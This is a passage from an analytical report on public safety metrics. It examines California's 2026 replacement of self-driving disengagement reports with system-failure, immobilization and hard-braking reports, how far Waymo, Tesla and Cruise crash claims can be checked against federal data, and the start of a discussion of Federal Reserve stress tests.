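A common metric lets people compare companies, and companies may use it to compare themselves with each other. In 2010 the United States required thousands of manufacturing facilities to report their greenhouse gas emissions. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2021) found that emissions fell by 7.9% after disclosure at facilities whose emissions had mostly not been public before. Tomar attributed part of the drop to managers seeing for the first time how their facilities compared with others. They could not have made that comparison using private metrics with different definitions. Comparable grades can improve safety too. After Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades in 1998, hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%, according to a study that Dranove and Jin cite.

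A series also shows change over time. Suppose a company's rate is 10 incidents per million miles in the last year of a regulator's old metric, and 4 the next year under a new metric with a narrower definition. The company may have improved, or the narrower definition may account for the drop. If both metrics had run together for one year and produced 10 and 4 for the same miles, readers would know the definition explained the whole drop. A short overlap is therefore useful even if everybody agrees the new metric is better.

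Finally, the public loses a figure that was defined before the result was known. A company that must report one measure with a fixed definition can't pick the best of five, so the overstatement in the table falls to zero, although the company can still game that measure. A private metric can provide much of the same benefit if the company publishes the definition in advance and commits to reporting the result whatever it is.

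### When keeping the old number is a mistake

Sometimes an official number does so much harm that the public would be better off without it. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania introduced report cards on heart surgery, based on how many patients died under each hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted imperfectly for how ill the patients were, so a hospital could improve its record by refusing to operate on the sickest people. Dranove and Jin discuss a 2003 study of Medicare patients, co-written by Dranove, which found that the report cards did lead providers to select their patients, and people who miss an operation they need can suffer lasting damage or die.

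This is stronger evidence of harm than anyone has produced for disengagement reports. A regulator with evidence this strong shouldn't wait for a perfect replacement before acting. But it could keep collecting the number without publishing it, which would ease the pressure on hospitals and preserve the series for later comparison.

Running two systems also costs money. Dranove and Jin summarise a model in which compulsory disclosure can cost society more than it is worth if cost is the only reason companies are silent. They also cite evidence that tougher financial disclosure rules drove smaller firms out of one American stock market. The expense depends on the metric. A self-driving company already logs its takeovers and can add them up cheaply, whereas a second laboratory test for every model of car would be expensive. A regulator could limit the cost by ending the overlap on a fixed date,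 but companies would again have a reason to delay the replacement.

Reputation may also keep private claims honest. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises a well-known model in which sellers maintain high quality because they expect it to bring them profits later. This works best when customers soon discover bad quality. If robotaxis have one serious crash per million miles, someone who rides 500 miles a year would experience one every 2,000 years on average. Passengers therefore have to rely on news reports and published figures, and the pedestrians a car might hit aren't its customers.

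Insurers see far more crashes than any passenger and lose money if they misjudge the risk. Grossman made the related suggestion that when buyers cannot verify a product's quality, the seller can guarantee it against breakdowns, which are easy to observe. A robotaxi company that promised to pay for every crash would have a strong reason to prevent crashes, and the public could learn something from a refusal to make that promise. But Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, while the chance of a crash also depends on other drivers. An insurer that knows a fleet's true risk also has no obligation to tell the public.

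Courts can punish a company that invents a crash rate, but they would find it much harder to act against one that publishes only the most favorable of five estimates, because that estimate is a genuine result.

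## Did California get a better metric after self-driving companies rejected disengagements?

California's experience gives some support to both views. On 28 April 2026 the state abolished the disengagement report, mostly for reasons the companies had given, but it now requires companies to report system failures, stranded cars, hard braking, collisions and miles driven. Some of these reports cover commercial robotaxi services and blocked streets, which the disengagement count missed. However, the report that directly replaces the count depends heavily on how a company classifies each takeover, and it is unclear whether the public will see each company's results.

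### From the 2014 rules to the last report

A 2012 law let companies test self-driving cars on California's roads, and the DMV issued its first testing rules in 2014. In 2018 it added rules for driverless testing and for commercial service. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a staff paper for a legislative hearing, companies had to report disengagements only for testing, not for paid passenger service under a commercial permit.

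In 2019, the year that set off the companies' public complaints, Waymo had about 110 disengagements over 1.45 million miles, or 0.076 per 1,000 miles. Cruise had 0.082 per 1,000 miles. Chance alone would typically move a count the size of Waymo's by about 10%, so the 8% gap between the two companies meant very little. Aurora's much higher rate of 10.6 came from only 13,429 miles.

In February 2026, the DMV published the final reports, which covered the year to 30 November 2025. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles that year, 4.19 million of them without a test driver.

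Despite the complaints of 2020, the rules the DMV formally proposed on 25 April 2025 would have expanded disengagement reporting and required it every month instead of every year. Aurora complained that the draft's definition of a disengagement was too broad. The draft also added reports on stranded cars and hard braking, as well as system failure reports for cars in commercial service.

### What companies and their critics asked for

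The California DMV received 80 written comments on the April draft, and 30 people spoke at a hearing in San Francisco that June. Volkswagen suggested that companies report harsh braking, system failures and traffic violations instead of disengagements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, wanted to end disengagement reports. It said any new report should cover events that matter for safety, such as system failures, and repeated the argument that counting takeovers can discourage test drivers from stepping in.

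Other companies also rejected disengagements but disagreed about what should replace them. Nuro, a self-driving car developer, preferred reports on stranded cars and hard braking. Stack, which develops self-driving trucks, wanted the state to follow the federal rules on crash reports. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, estimated the proposed reports could cost the industry more than $50 million.

Volkswagen recommended system failure reports for test fleets but asked the DMV to exempt privately owned Level 3 cars, in which the system drives but a human must be ready to take back control. It argued that manufacturers have limited access to data from these cars. The DMV still required the reports but let manufacturers omit the date, time, location and identification number for privately owned cars, to protect their owners' privacy.

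Waymo made the most ambitious proposal, which was for experienced companies to report how often their cars had serious crashes compared with human drivers, instead of reporting disengagements and hard braking. The DMV called this a "compelling alternative" but refused, because small companies could not produce statistically meaningful results and because it wanted to spot problems sooner. A simple calculation supports the DMV. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles and a new company's cars were ten times as dangerous, the company would still have a 61% chance of having no injury crashes in 50,000 miles, the minimum for a light vehicle before driverless testing.

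Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, wanted monthly disengagement reports in addition to the new data. It also wanted companies to break down their mileage by vehicle model and software version, which would have let readers see whether an update made the cars better or worse. San Francisco's transportation agencies asked the state to keep disengagement rates too.

In December 2025 the California DMV removed disengagements from the draft rules and extended system failure reports to testing. It explained that companies had asked for this change to avoid "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations". It published a further revision in January 2026 and kept the change in the final rules.

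### What companies must report now

| Report | What counts | During testing | In commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably | Monthly, for cars with a test driver | Quarterly, for Level 3 cars |
| Vehicle immobilizations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely | Monthly, for driverless cars | Quarterly, for Level 4 and 5 cars |
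| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 m/s while braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more | Monthly | No report |
| Collisions | Crashes in California that the company must report under the federal rules | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Miles on public roads | Monthly | Quarterly |

Cars at Levels 4 and 5 do not need a human ready to take over. The Assembly committee's staff say companies must file system failure reports under both testing and commercial permits, but the California DMV says that in commercial service the reports apply to Level 3 cars. By the DMV's account, a driverless robotaxi that develops a fault, pulls over and later recovers by itself would not appear in either the system failure reports or the immobilization reports.

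The DMV gave companies 120 days, until 26 August 2026, to prepare for the new testing reports. Waymo had asked for at least six months. The first reports on commercial service were due after 30 September 2026, the end of the first full calendar quarter under the new rules. There was no wait for collision data because companies were already reporting their crashes.

The timetable leaves a gap of almost nine months between the last year of disengagement reports, which ended on 30 November 2025, and the start of the monthly reports on test drivers' takeovers. A company that applies for a commercial permit must list its system failures from the previous year, which may fill part of the gap for the DMV. But companies never reported both metrics for the same period, so readers will not know how much of any drop comes from better software and how much from the narrower definition.

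### Whether a system failure is a better thing to count

The DMV's main reason for the change was that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It wrote that the old rule had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". But according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the old definition covered only failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safety, so companies would not have had to report a driver switching to manual at the end of a shift.

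The DMV's description seems to fit its own April 2025 draft better. Nuro objected that the expanded reports would include disengagements unrelated to safety and overwhelm companies and the DMV with data of little value. The DMV's criticism may still be fair of the data it had received, since companies such as Aurora and Toyota had reported many precautionary takeovers. But if the problem was that companies read the definition too broadly, the state could have clarified it and kept the count. It could also have specified when test drivers should take over, as the analyst Pete Kelly suggested in 2020.

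The new rule should at least stop penalizing cautious companies. In the earlier example, two fleets with equally good software should now both report one system failure per 10,000 miles, because the cautious fleet's nine extra takeovers were precautions.

But the company itself decides, when it files its report, which of the cautious fleet's ten takeovers responded to a real failure. Some cases are easy to classify. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Tiny rounding errors had produced a false mismatch in the car's location, which shut down the driving system, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. If a test driver had been there to take over in time, the event would clearly have counted as a system failure under the new rule.

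A takeover is harder to classify when all the equipment works but the software misjudges a cyclist's speed and the driver has to brake. The old definition covered this case because the driver had to take over for safety. The new definition covers it only if the misjudgement counts as a "malfunction or degradation".

Suppose a company's drivers take control 20 times in 100,000 miles. Two takeovers follow a sensor fault or a software crash, six follow a dangerous misjudgement by software that is running normally, and 12 are precautions. Under the old rule, the company might have reported 8 disengagements if it read the definition strictly, or 20 if it included the precautions. Under the new rule, it might report 2 system failures on a narrow reading or 8 on a broad one. The narrow reading would leave out the six misjudgements, which are probably the best evidence of how well the car drives.

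The DMV seems to intend the broad reading. Each report must describe the underlying cause, and the list of possible causes includes weather, construction and the actions of other road users, none of which is a broken part. The definition also covers times when the system's performance is merely "degraded or inhibited". But companies have a reason to prefer the narrow reading, because the DMV will look at their system failures when it decides whether to allow a commercial service. California has set no maximum, but a company about to apply will not want to report many failures. Disengagement counts mostly threatened a company's reputation, so companies may be under more pressure to game the new metric.

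The DMV can ask for more information about any system failure, and it can suspend a company's commercial permit if the company submitted misleading information. But these powers are most useful when the DMV already suspects that something is missing, because a takeover that the company classified as a precaution would not appear in the reports.

### Stranded cars and hard braking

Immobilization reports are the clearest improvement, because they measure a harm that residents had complained about for years. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote in January 2023 that self-driving cars had blocked traffic for anywhere from minutes to hours. The DMV learned of such incidents only through social media and the news, according to the Assembly committee's staff. Companies must now report how long each car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks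 or got stuck together with other cars from the same company.

However, the new definition counts a stop only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it. A robotaxi that blocked a junction for 20 minutes and then drove away by itself, or after advice from a remote assistant, would not count. Waymo had asked the DMV to make clear that only cars needing human or remote intervention should count. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The staff paper uses the blackout to show why immobilization reports matter, but it also notes that Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips. Many of the 1,593 stops might therefore not have been reported under the new definition.

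The state could close this gap with a time limit, for example by counting every stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane unless ordinary traffic caused it. This would include some harmless stops, but drivers behind a stationary car care more about how long it blocks the road than about who eventually moves it.

Hard braking leaves companies less room for judgement because the car's sensors can measure it. The threshold of 5 m/s² is about half the acceleration due to gravity, and a 3 m/s drop in speed is just under 7 mph. Each report must include the location, the kind of object the car was braking for, how far away it was and how quickly the gap was closing. These details should help the DMV distinguish a car that brakes for a child from one that brakes for a plastic bag.

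The hard-braking count alone is ambiguous, as the disengagement count was, because hard braking can prevent a crash or cause one. But there is some evidence that it can reveal a real problem. A study cited by the committee's staff found that 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Federal investigators also examined Cruise after complaints that its cars braked inappropriately hard and other vehicles ran into them. They closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise recalled its software to fix the fault.

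Waymo wanted a hard-braking threshold of 8 m/s² and reports only from roads of 35 mph or more, which it said could cut the number of reports by over 98%. The DMV accepted the limit on roads but rejected the higher threshold because it would exclude many events relevant to safety. Under the road limit, companies don't have to report a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian on a 25 mph street, although pedestrians are common on such streets. They also don't have to report hard braking in commercial service, when cars carry paying passengers.

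### What outsiders will be able to check

The disengagement reports let anyone see each company's miles and disengagements. The California DMV has explained how companies must file the new reports, but that explanation sets no date or format for publishing each company's results. By December 2026, the DMV should have received several months of testing reports and at least one round of commercial reports. It is unclear whether the public will get each company's figures from them.

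The rules also protect confidential business information, including trade secrets. A company could use this protection to resist a public records request, for example by arguing that disclosing the causes of its system failures would reveal how its software works. The DMV would then know more about the company's safety than it did before 2026, but the public might know less.

If the DMV publishes the data, some of it will be much easier to check than the disengagement count. Companies must report the latitude and longitude of each immobilization to four decimal places, or within about 11 metres. Residents and journalists could compare these reports with emergency calls, bus delays and videos of stuck cars. Finding ten blocked junctions that a company had not reported would be good evidence of a problem. Outsiders can also check many collisions against police records, but they have no similar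 way to check system failures, because the only witness to a test driver's takeover is usually a company employee.

The new reports will at least be easier to compare, because the DMV's templates fix the format, field names and units for every company. Monthly testing reports could also reveal a deterioration long before yearly reports would. The DMV could have gained both advantages without ending the disengagement count, by putting disengagements into the same templates, as its April 2025 draft would have allowed.

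### Why the DMV changed its mind

The companies' objections were probably the immediate reason the DMV changed its position on disengagement reporting. It wanted more reporting in April 2025 but none by December. In its final explanation, the DMV wrote that it "accepts the comments" from the industry that disengagements had the weakest link to safety among the measures in the draft.

The companies got only some of what they wanted. They lost on Waymo's crash comparison, the higher braking threshold and minimum test mileages. The DMV also required monthly reports during testing, though several companies had asked for quarterly ones. Waymo had estimated that the April draft would cost it tens of millions of dollars over two years, with the reports on braking, immobilizations and system failures among the main expenses. The DMV simplified all three reports but kept them, so the companies did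 not escape scrutiny.

The Cruise crash influenced the state's enforcement powers more than its choice of metric. In August 2023, days after another state agency had let Cruise expand its paid service, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke the company's permits, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet. When Cruise showed officials the video of the crash, it allegedly paused the video before the dragging.

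The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company never got them back. General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can impose smaller penalties than suspension, such as cutting a company's fleet, operating hours or service area, or requiring a human in the car. The California Assembly Transportation Committee notes that these powers resemble the limits Cruise accepted voluntarily.

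A better metric would not have solved the main problem in the Cruise case, which was that officials saw an incomplete video. The car had no test driver to take over, and Cruise's low disengagement rate in earlier tests did not show how a driverless car would behave with a person underneath it. The new rules would record such an event as a collision, and perhaps also as an immobilization, but officials would still need the original recording if a company showed them an incomplete one.

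San Francisco's blocked streets better explain the immobilization reports. The DMV included these reports in its April 2025 draft, before companies commented on it. Complaints about blocked streets also led to a 2024 state law that required emergency telephone lines for first responders and let police issue notices to companies whose cars break traffic laws. Having to write that law into its rules gave the DMV another reason to revise them, but the law's main provisions did not concern disengagements.

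The growth of driverless travel had meanwhile made the old metric less useful. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers, and companies did not have to include commercial driving in their disengagement reports. Even in testing, nearly half of the miles in the final year had no test driver. California therefore needed a measure for cars without drivers, but that doesn't explain why it stopped counting disengagements over the other 4.8 million or so test miles, which still had a driver behind the wheel. The companies' objections are the best explanation for that decision.

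## Can the safety figures that self-driving companies publish instead be checked?

Waymo, Tesla and Cruise have all published figures to show that their cars crash less often than human drivers. Outsiders can recompute most of Waymo's figures because Waymo bases them on federally required crash reports and publishes its mileage. Tesla files the same kind of report but bases its headline figure on its own crash count, and its comparison with the average driver exaggerates its advantage. Cruise's 2023 figures covered too few miles to reveal much about serious crashes.

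### The federal crash reports

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has ordered named companies to report certain crashes of cars that drive themselves or assist the driver. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't leave out a crash because the driver grabbed the wheel just before impact. A company must also report an alleged crash, even if it disputes the allegation. NHTSA publishes the reports every month.

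This gives outsiders a count of crashes under a definition that the companies did not write, but not a crash rate, because companies don't have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. Some commenters in 2026 wanted the order to collect more data, but NHTSA left it unchanged. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice NHTSA published that May, describes the order as an early warning of defects and not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

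The latest amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and narrowed the reporting requirement. If another vehicle bumps a self-driving car and the damage is likely to be under $1,000, the company no longer has to report it unless the crash meets one of the more serious criteria, such as an air bag firing or someone going to hospital. NHTSA had found that reports of minor bumps seldom helped it identify defects. Because of this change, the total number of crashes a company reports may drop in mid-2025 even if its driving is no safer.

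### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's online safety hub. To calculate crash rates, the company takes its crashes from the federal reports, sorts them by severity and divides the number in each category by its mileage. It includes crashes that were someone else's fault and counts injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car.

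The human rate comes from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo raises the human injury rate using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. The resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix.

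| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers over the same miles | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Air bag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for any error in the human benchmark rate.

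Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. It is much smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 that involved an injury, compared with 169 expected for human drivers, and they make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

The overall result holds under fairly harsh assumptions. Without the correction for unreported human crashes, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo supplies the mileage itself, but the reduction would disappear entirely only if Waymo had overstated its miles more than fivefold. The serious-injury figure is less certain because it is based on three crashes, and Waymo leaves a case out of that category until it has the police report. If three omitted cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 90%.

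Newer vehicles explain little of the gap in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers, although critics could also object that the human benchmark includes old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that Swiss Re, a reinsurer, did with Waymo. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

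David Zipper, a transport researcher at MIT, wrote in January 2026 that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than "an equivalent one driven by a human" (reported in Fortune, 2026). His view seems too sceptical about Waymo's injury crashes on city streets, but reasonable as an objection to broader claims. Waymo has no public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers to compare itself with, and it can't adjust for the time of day. It also hasn't driven far enough to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths.

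### What Waymo releases and what it keeps

Anyone can download Waymo's mileage in each city, the federal report number of each crash it counted, and its miles in each small area of the map. Sceptics can therefore check whether Waymo's cars kept to quiet streets, which they couldn't do with the hypothetical robotaxi company in the first section. Waymo (2025) also logs changes to its data and methods in its release notes and links to old versions, which makes it harder for the company to switch to a more flattering measure without anyone noticing.

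Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. The most recent study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into 11 types. Peer reviewers haven't examined the later miles, but the result has been stable. An earlier paper by the same group found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles.

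Other researchers can partly get around Waymo's control of the mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars and human drivers, which requires no mileage data. If a company's cars are unusually good at intersections, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of its total, however far the cars have driven. But the mix can't show whether the total is high or low.

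Only Waymo holds the sensor recordings, the records of near misses and the evidence it uses to decide that new software is ready for the road. That evidence is important because Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough through an internal "safety case", a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. It doesn't present the crash comparison as proof that they are.

In January 2022, Waymo sued the California DMV to stop it from releasing parts of Waymo's permit application under the state's public records law. The disputed passages included how Waymo would handle emergencies and what it would do if a car went somewhere it shouldn't. Waymo argued that they were trade secrets, and a Sacramento judge granted an injunction the following month. Some of this material may well have been useful to competitors, but without it outsiders can't check Waymo's reasons for expecting the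 next version to be as safe, although they can check how often its cars have crashed.

### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla long published quarterly crash figures for its older Autopilot software. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with the software on and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. The comparison ignored the type of road. Tesla later estimated that the average American driver has a major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and every 505,000 miles elsewhere, or about every 700,000 miles overall. A system used only on highways would therefore look twice as safe as the average driver even if it made no difference.

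In November 2025 Tesla began publishing separate figures for its more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. It separated highways from other roads and defined a major collision as one in which an air bag or a similar single-use safety device fires. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) gave the North American total as 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles, or one per 5.1 million. Electrek reported that the average distance between major collisions rose to 5.3 million miles during 2026, compared with 660,000 for the average driver. That is an eightfold advantage, and by November 2026 Tesla was claiming a ninefold one.

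Separating highways from other roads was an improvement. In the November 2025 report, about 36% of FSD miles were off the highway, and by Tesla's estimates that mix alone would lengthen the distance between crashes by only about a quarter. But Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, noted in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla's definition of a highway is unclear. Interstates are far safer than many rural state highways, so a vague definition can hide a large difference in safety.

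The crash definitions are a more serious problem. Tesla says it took the human rate from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. Cars often need towing after crashes that fire no air bag, so the human total includes crashes that Tesla would leave out of its own. Reuters consulted 11 traffic-safety researchers about Tesla's figures, and Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats* reported that the Reuters investigation found the figures inflated by a factor of three. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out in a letter to NHTSA that Tesla could have used federal data on air bag crashes (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

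Vehicle age also matters, because the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks many of a new Tesla's safety features. Tesla calls a comparison within its own fleet the most direct one. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) collects the figures for manually driven Teslas, and FSD's advantage over them looks much smaller.

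| Drivers compared with FSD | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage at 5.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Average US driver, by Tesla's estimate | 660,000 | 8.0 times |
| Teslas driven manually without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| Teslas driven manually with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |

Tesla makes the stricter comparison when it argues for approval in Europe. *Article 39*, Tesla's online summary of its evidence, claims 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the class of road. That would mean the manually driven cars have 1.7 to 3.2 times as many. However, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla also gave Swedish and Dutch regulators its self-published figures, which researchers called misleading.

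Even the comparison within the fleet may favour FSD. Drivers choose when to turn it on, and Koopman cites reports that it switches off in sun glare, leaving the human to drive the harder miles. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the software was active in the five seconds before the crash, whereas the federal window is 30 seconds. If a crash destroys the car's communications equipment, Tesla's automatic count may miss it. Koopman concluded that a fair comparison might or might not show that FSD is more dangerous than manual driving.

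### Redacted reports

Tesla's count could be checked against its federal reports, but NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for three fields in them: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. The senators wrote that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts crash details. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that in two fatal crashes, Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, and that Tesla redacted the reasons.

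Outsiders can still see the type of road and whether an air bag fired in Tesla's crashes, so the senators went too far when they asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact "all details" of them. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter post critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) used the federal data to count 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in which an air bag fired in the first nine months of 2026. Crashes on roads other than highways had nearly tripled in a year.

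But that count can't confirm or refute Tesla's rate. The federal data include crashes involving other Tesla driver-assistance software and use the longer window, and without the software version it is hard to pick out the FSD crashes. The mileage figures come only from Tesla. Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than miles, which would be worrying, but it also reports that city driving grew from 36% to 42% of FSD's miles, and that change alone would raise the crash rate somewhat.

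Not every Tesla report is redacted. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a readable account from September 2026, in which a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later reported seeking medical care. A description like this lets readers judge whether the software made a mistake, and it is hard to see why similar accounts of FSD crashes must stay secret.

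### How the driver-assistance label changes the record

Because Tesla labelled FSD as driver assistance, the system did not appear in California's disengagement reports. In letters to the DMV that became public in 2021, Tesla's lawyers wrote that they expected the feature for city streets to remain driver assistance at its general release. Meanwhile, Elon Musk was promising the public cars that would drive themselves.

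The label may be accurate, since an FSD driver is supposed to watch the road at all times. But a test driver in a Waymo had much the same job, and Waymo had to tell the state when that driver took over to prevent a crash. No one had to report such takeovers by Tesla customers, even though Tesla's fleet had by far the most of them, so Tesla never needed to argue that disengagements were a bad metric.

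The federal order closes much of this gap because it also covers driver assistance, but it requires less reporting for driver assistance than for self-driving. Suppose a Tesla running FSD hits a parked car and needs a tow, but no air bag fires and nobody goes to hospital. Tesla has to report the crash if the car is one of the Texas robotaxis that it reports as self-driving, but not if the car is a customer's, so the customer's crash would be missing from the public record.

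NHTSA also warns against using the reports to compare makers of driver-assistance systems. Tesla's cars send crash data back automatically, while some other manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner complains. A raw count could therefore make Tesla look worse than a rival that learns of a smaller share of its cars' crashes.

### What Cruise's figures could show before October 2023

In September 2023 Cruise claimed that over its first million driverless miles its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers, 74% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury, and 94% fewer in which its car was the main cause. Cruise and General Motors worked on the human benchmark with researchers at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech, who analysed 5.6 million miles of ride-hailing trips in San Francisco.

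In some ways this was a better comparison than Waymo's. It compared robotaxis with people doing the same job in the same city, and it used recorded driving, which picks up minor crashes that are never reported to the police. But outsiders could not easily reproduce it. According to Waymo's hub, no public source gives both crashes and mileage for ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. The university researchers made the benchmark more credible, but they didn't publish the raw data. The 94% figure also depended on judgements about which car was the main cause of a collision.

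Cruise's own crashes were easier to check, because it had to report them to NHTSA and California. The researchers Chen and Shladover later compared driverless Cruise and Waymo cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco.

Even if every number was right, a million miles was too short a distance to judge the risk of severe crashes. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 0.39 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. At that rate, a company would have a 68% chance of driving a million miles without such a crash. At five times that rate, it would still have a 14% chance. Cruise's data could support a claim about minor collisions, which are common, but the public was likely to take it as a claim about safety in general.

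The figures also left out what a car does after a collision. A collision count would record the October 2023 crash as one event whether or not the Cruise car had dragged the pedestrian. It would also miss any car that blocked a fire engine without hitting anything.

Cruise was penalized for omitting the dragging from its first official reports to NHTSA, but not for its comparison with human drivers. The penalties were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million civil penalty, and it separately admitted to filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

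### Who supplies the miles

The senators asked NHTSA to require mileage, fleet size and road type, along with the data behind any public safety claim. That would let outsiders calculate Tesla's crash rate without relying on the company's own count. NHTSA objects that collecting mileage would change the order's purpose and make it more burdensome, and that the agency can already request mileage during an investigation. But an investigation doesn't help the public compare companies, and the burden of reporting miles seems modest because Tesla and Waymo already publish totals and California requires mileage from companies that test or operate self-driving cars there.

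NHTSA also declined to require independent verification of crash reports, because verification would delay them. It checks police reports, news stories and drivers' complaints for crashes that companies didn't report. This is a reasonable trade-off for a system meant to catch defects early, but it can fail. Koopman notes that NHTSA was investigating Tesla's crash reporting in 2025.

The order's future is not settled. NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation. The Office of Management and Budget also lists a separate plan for a rule on how to assess self-driving cars, which would identify metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes". AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, supported a three-year extension of the order and called it the main structured way for NHTSA to get timely, mandatory data on these crashes.

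Waymo deserves credit for releasing its mileage and locations, which no federal rule required. Those data are useful mainly because readers can match them to the crash reports that NHTSA orders Waymo to file, including any that make the company look bad. Tesla files reports under the same order and releases much less, so outsiders can see that its crashes are increasing but can't work out its crash rate. If NHTSA had ended the order once companies began to publish their own comparisons, readers would have had to trust Waymo's crash count as well as its mileage.

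## Did the banks' challenge to the Federal Reserve's stress tests improve or weaken them?

Large American banks sued to see how the Federal Reserve calculated its stress test results and to comment on the method, rather than offering safety figures of their own. They got most of what they wanted. The rules that the Fed adopted on 30 September 2026 open the test's models to criticism and should make capital requirements steadier from year to year, but they probably also make the test easier to game. It is too early to say whether the rules will lower capital requirements. That depends largely on how the Fed models bank revenue, and the Fed is still taking comments on part of that model.

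### From a recession scenario to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is roughly the money that belongs to its shareholders. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators divide it by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more. A bank with $130 billion of capital and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 13.0%.

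The Fed begins the yearly test by writing a scenario for a severe recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39%, according to Global Finance's *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test* (2026). Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden shock to financial markets.

The Fed then runs data from each bank through its own models. Some estimate the bank's losses from loans, trading and operational problems such as fraud, and others estimate its revenue after expenses. If the bank in the example lost $60 billion and earned $28 billion, its capital would fall by $32 billion to $98 billion and its ratio would fall to 9.8%, leaving aside taxes and any change in its risk-weighted assets.

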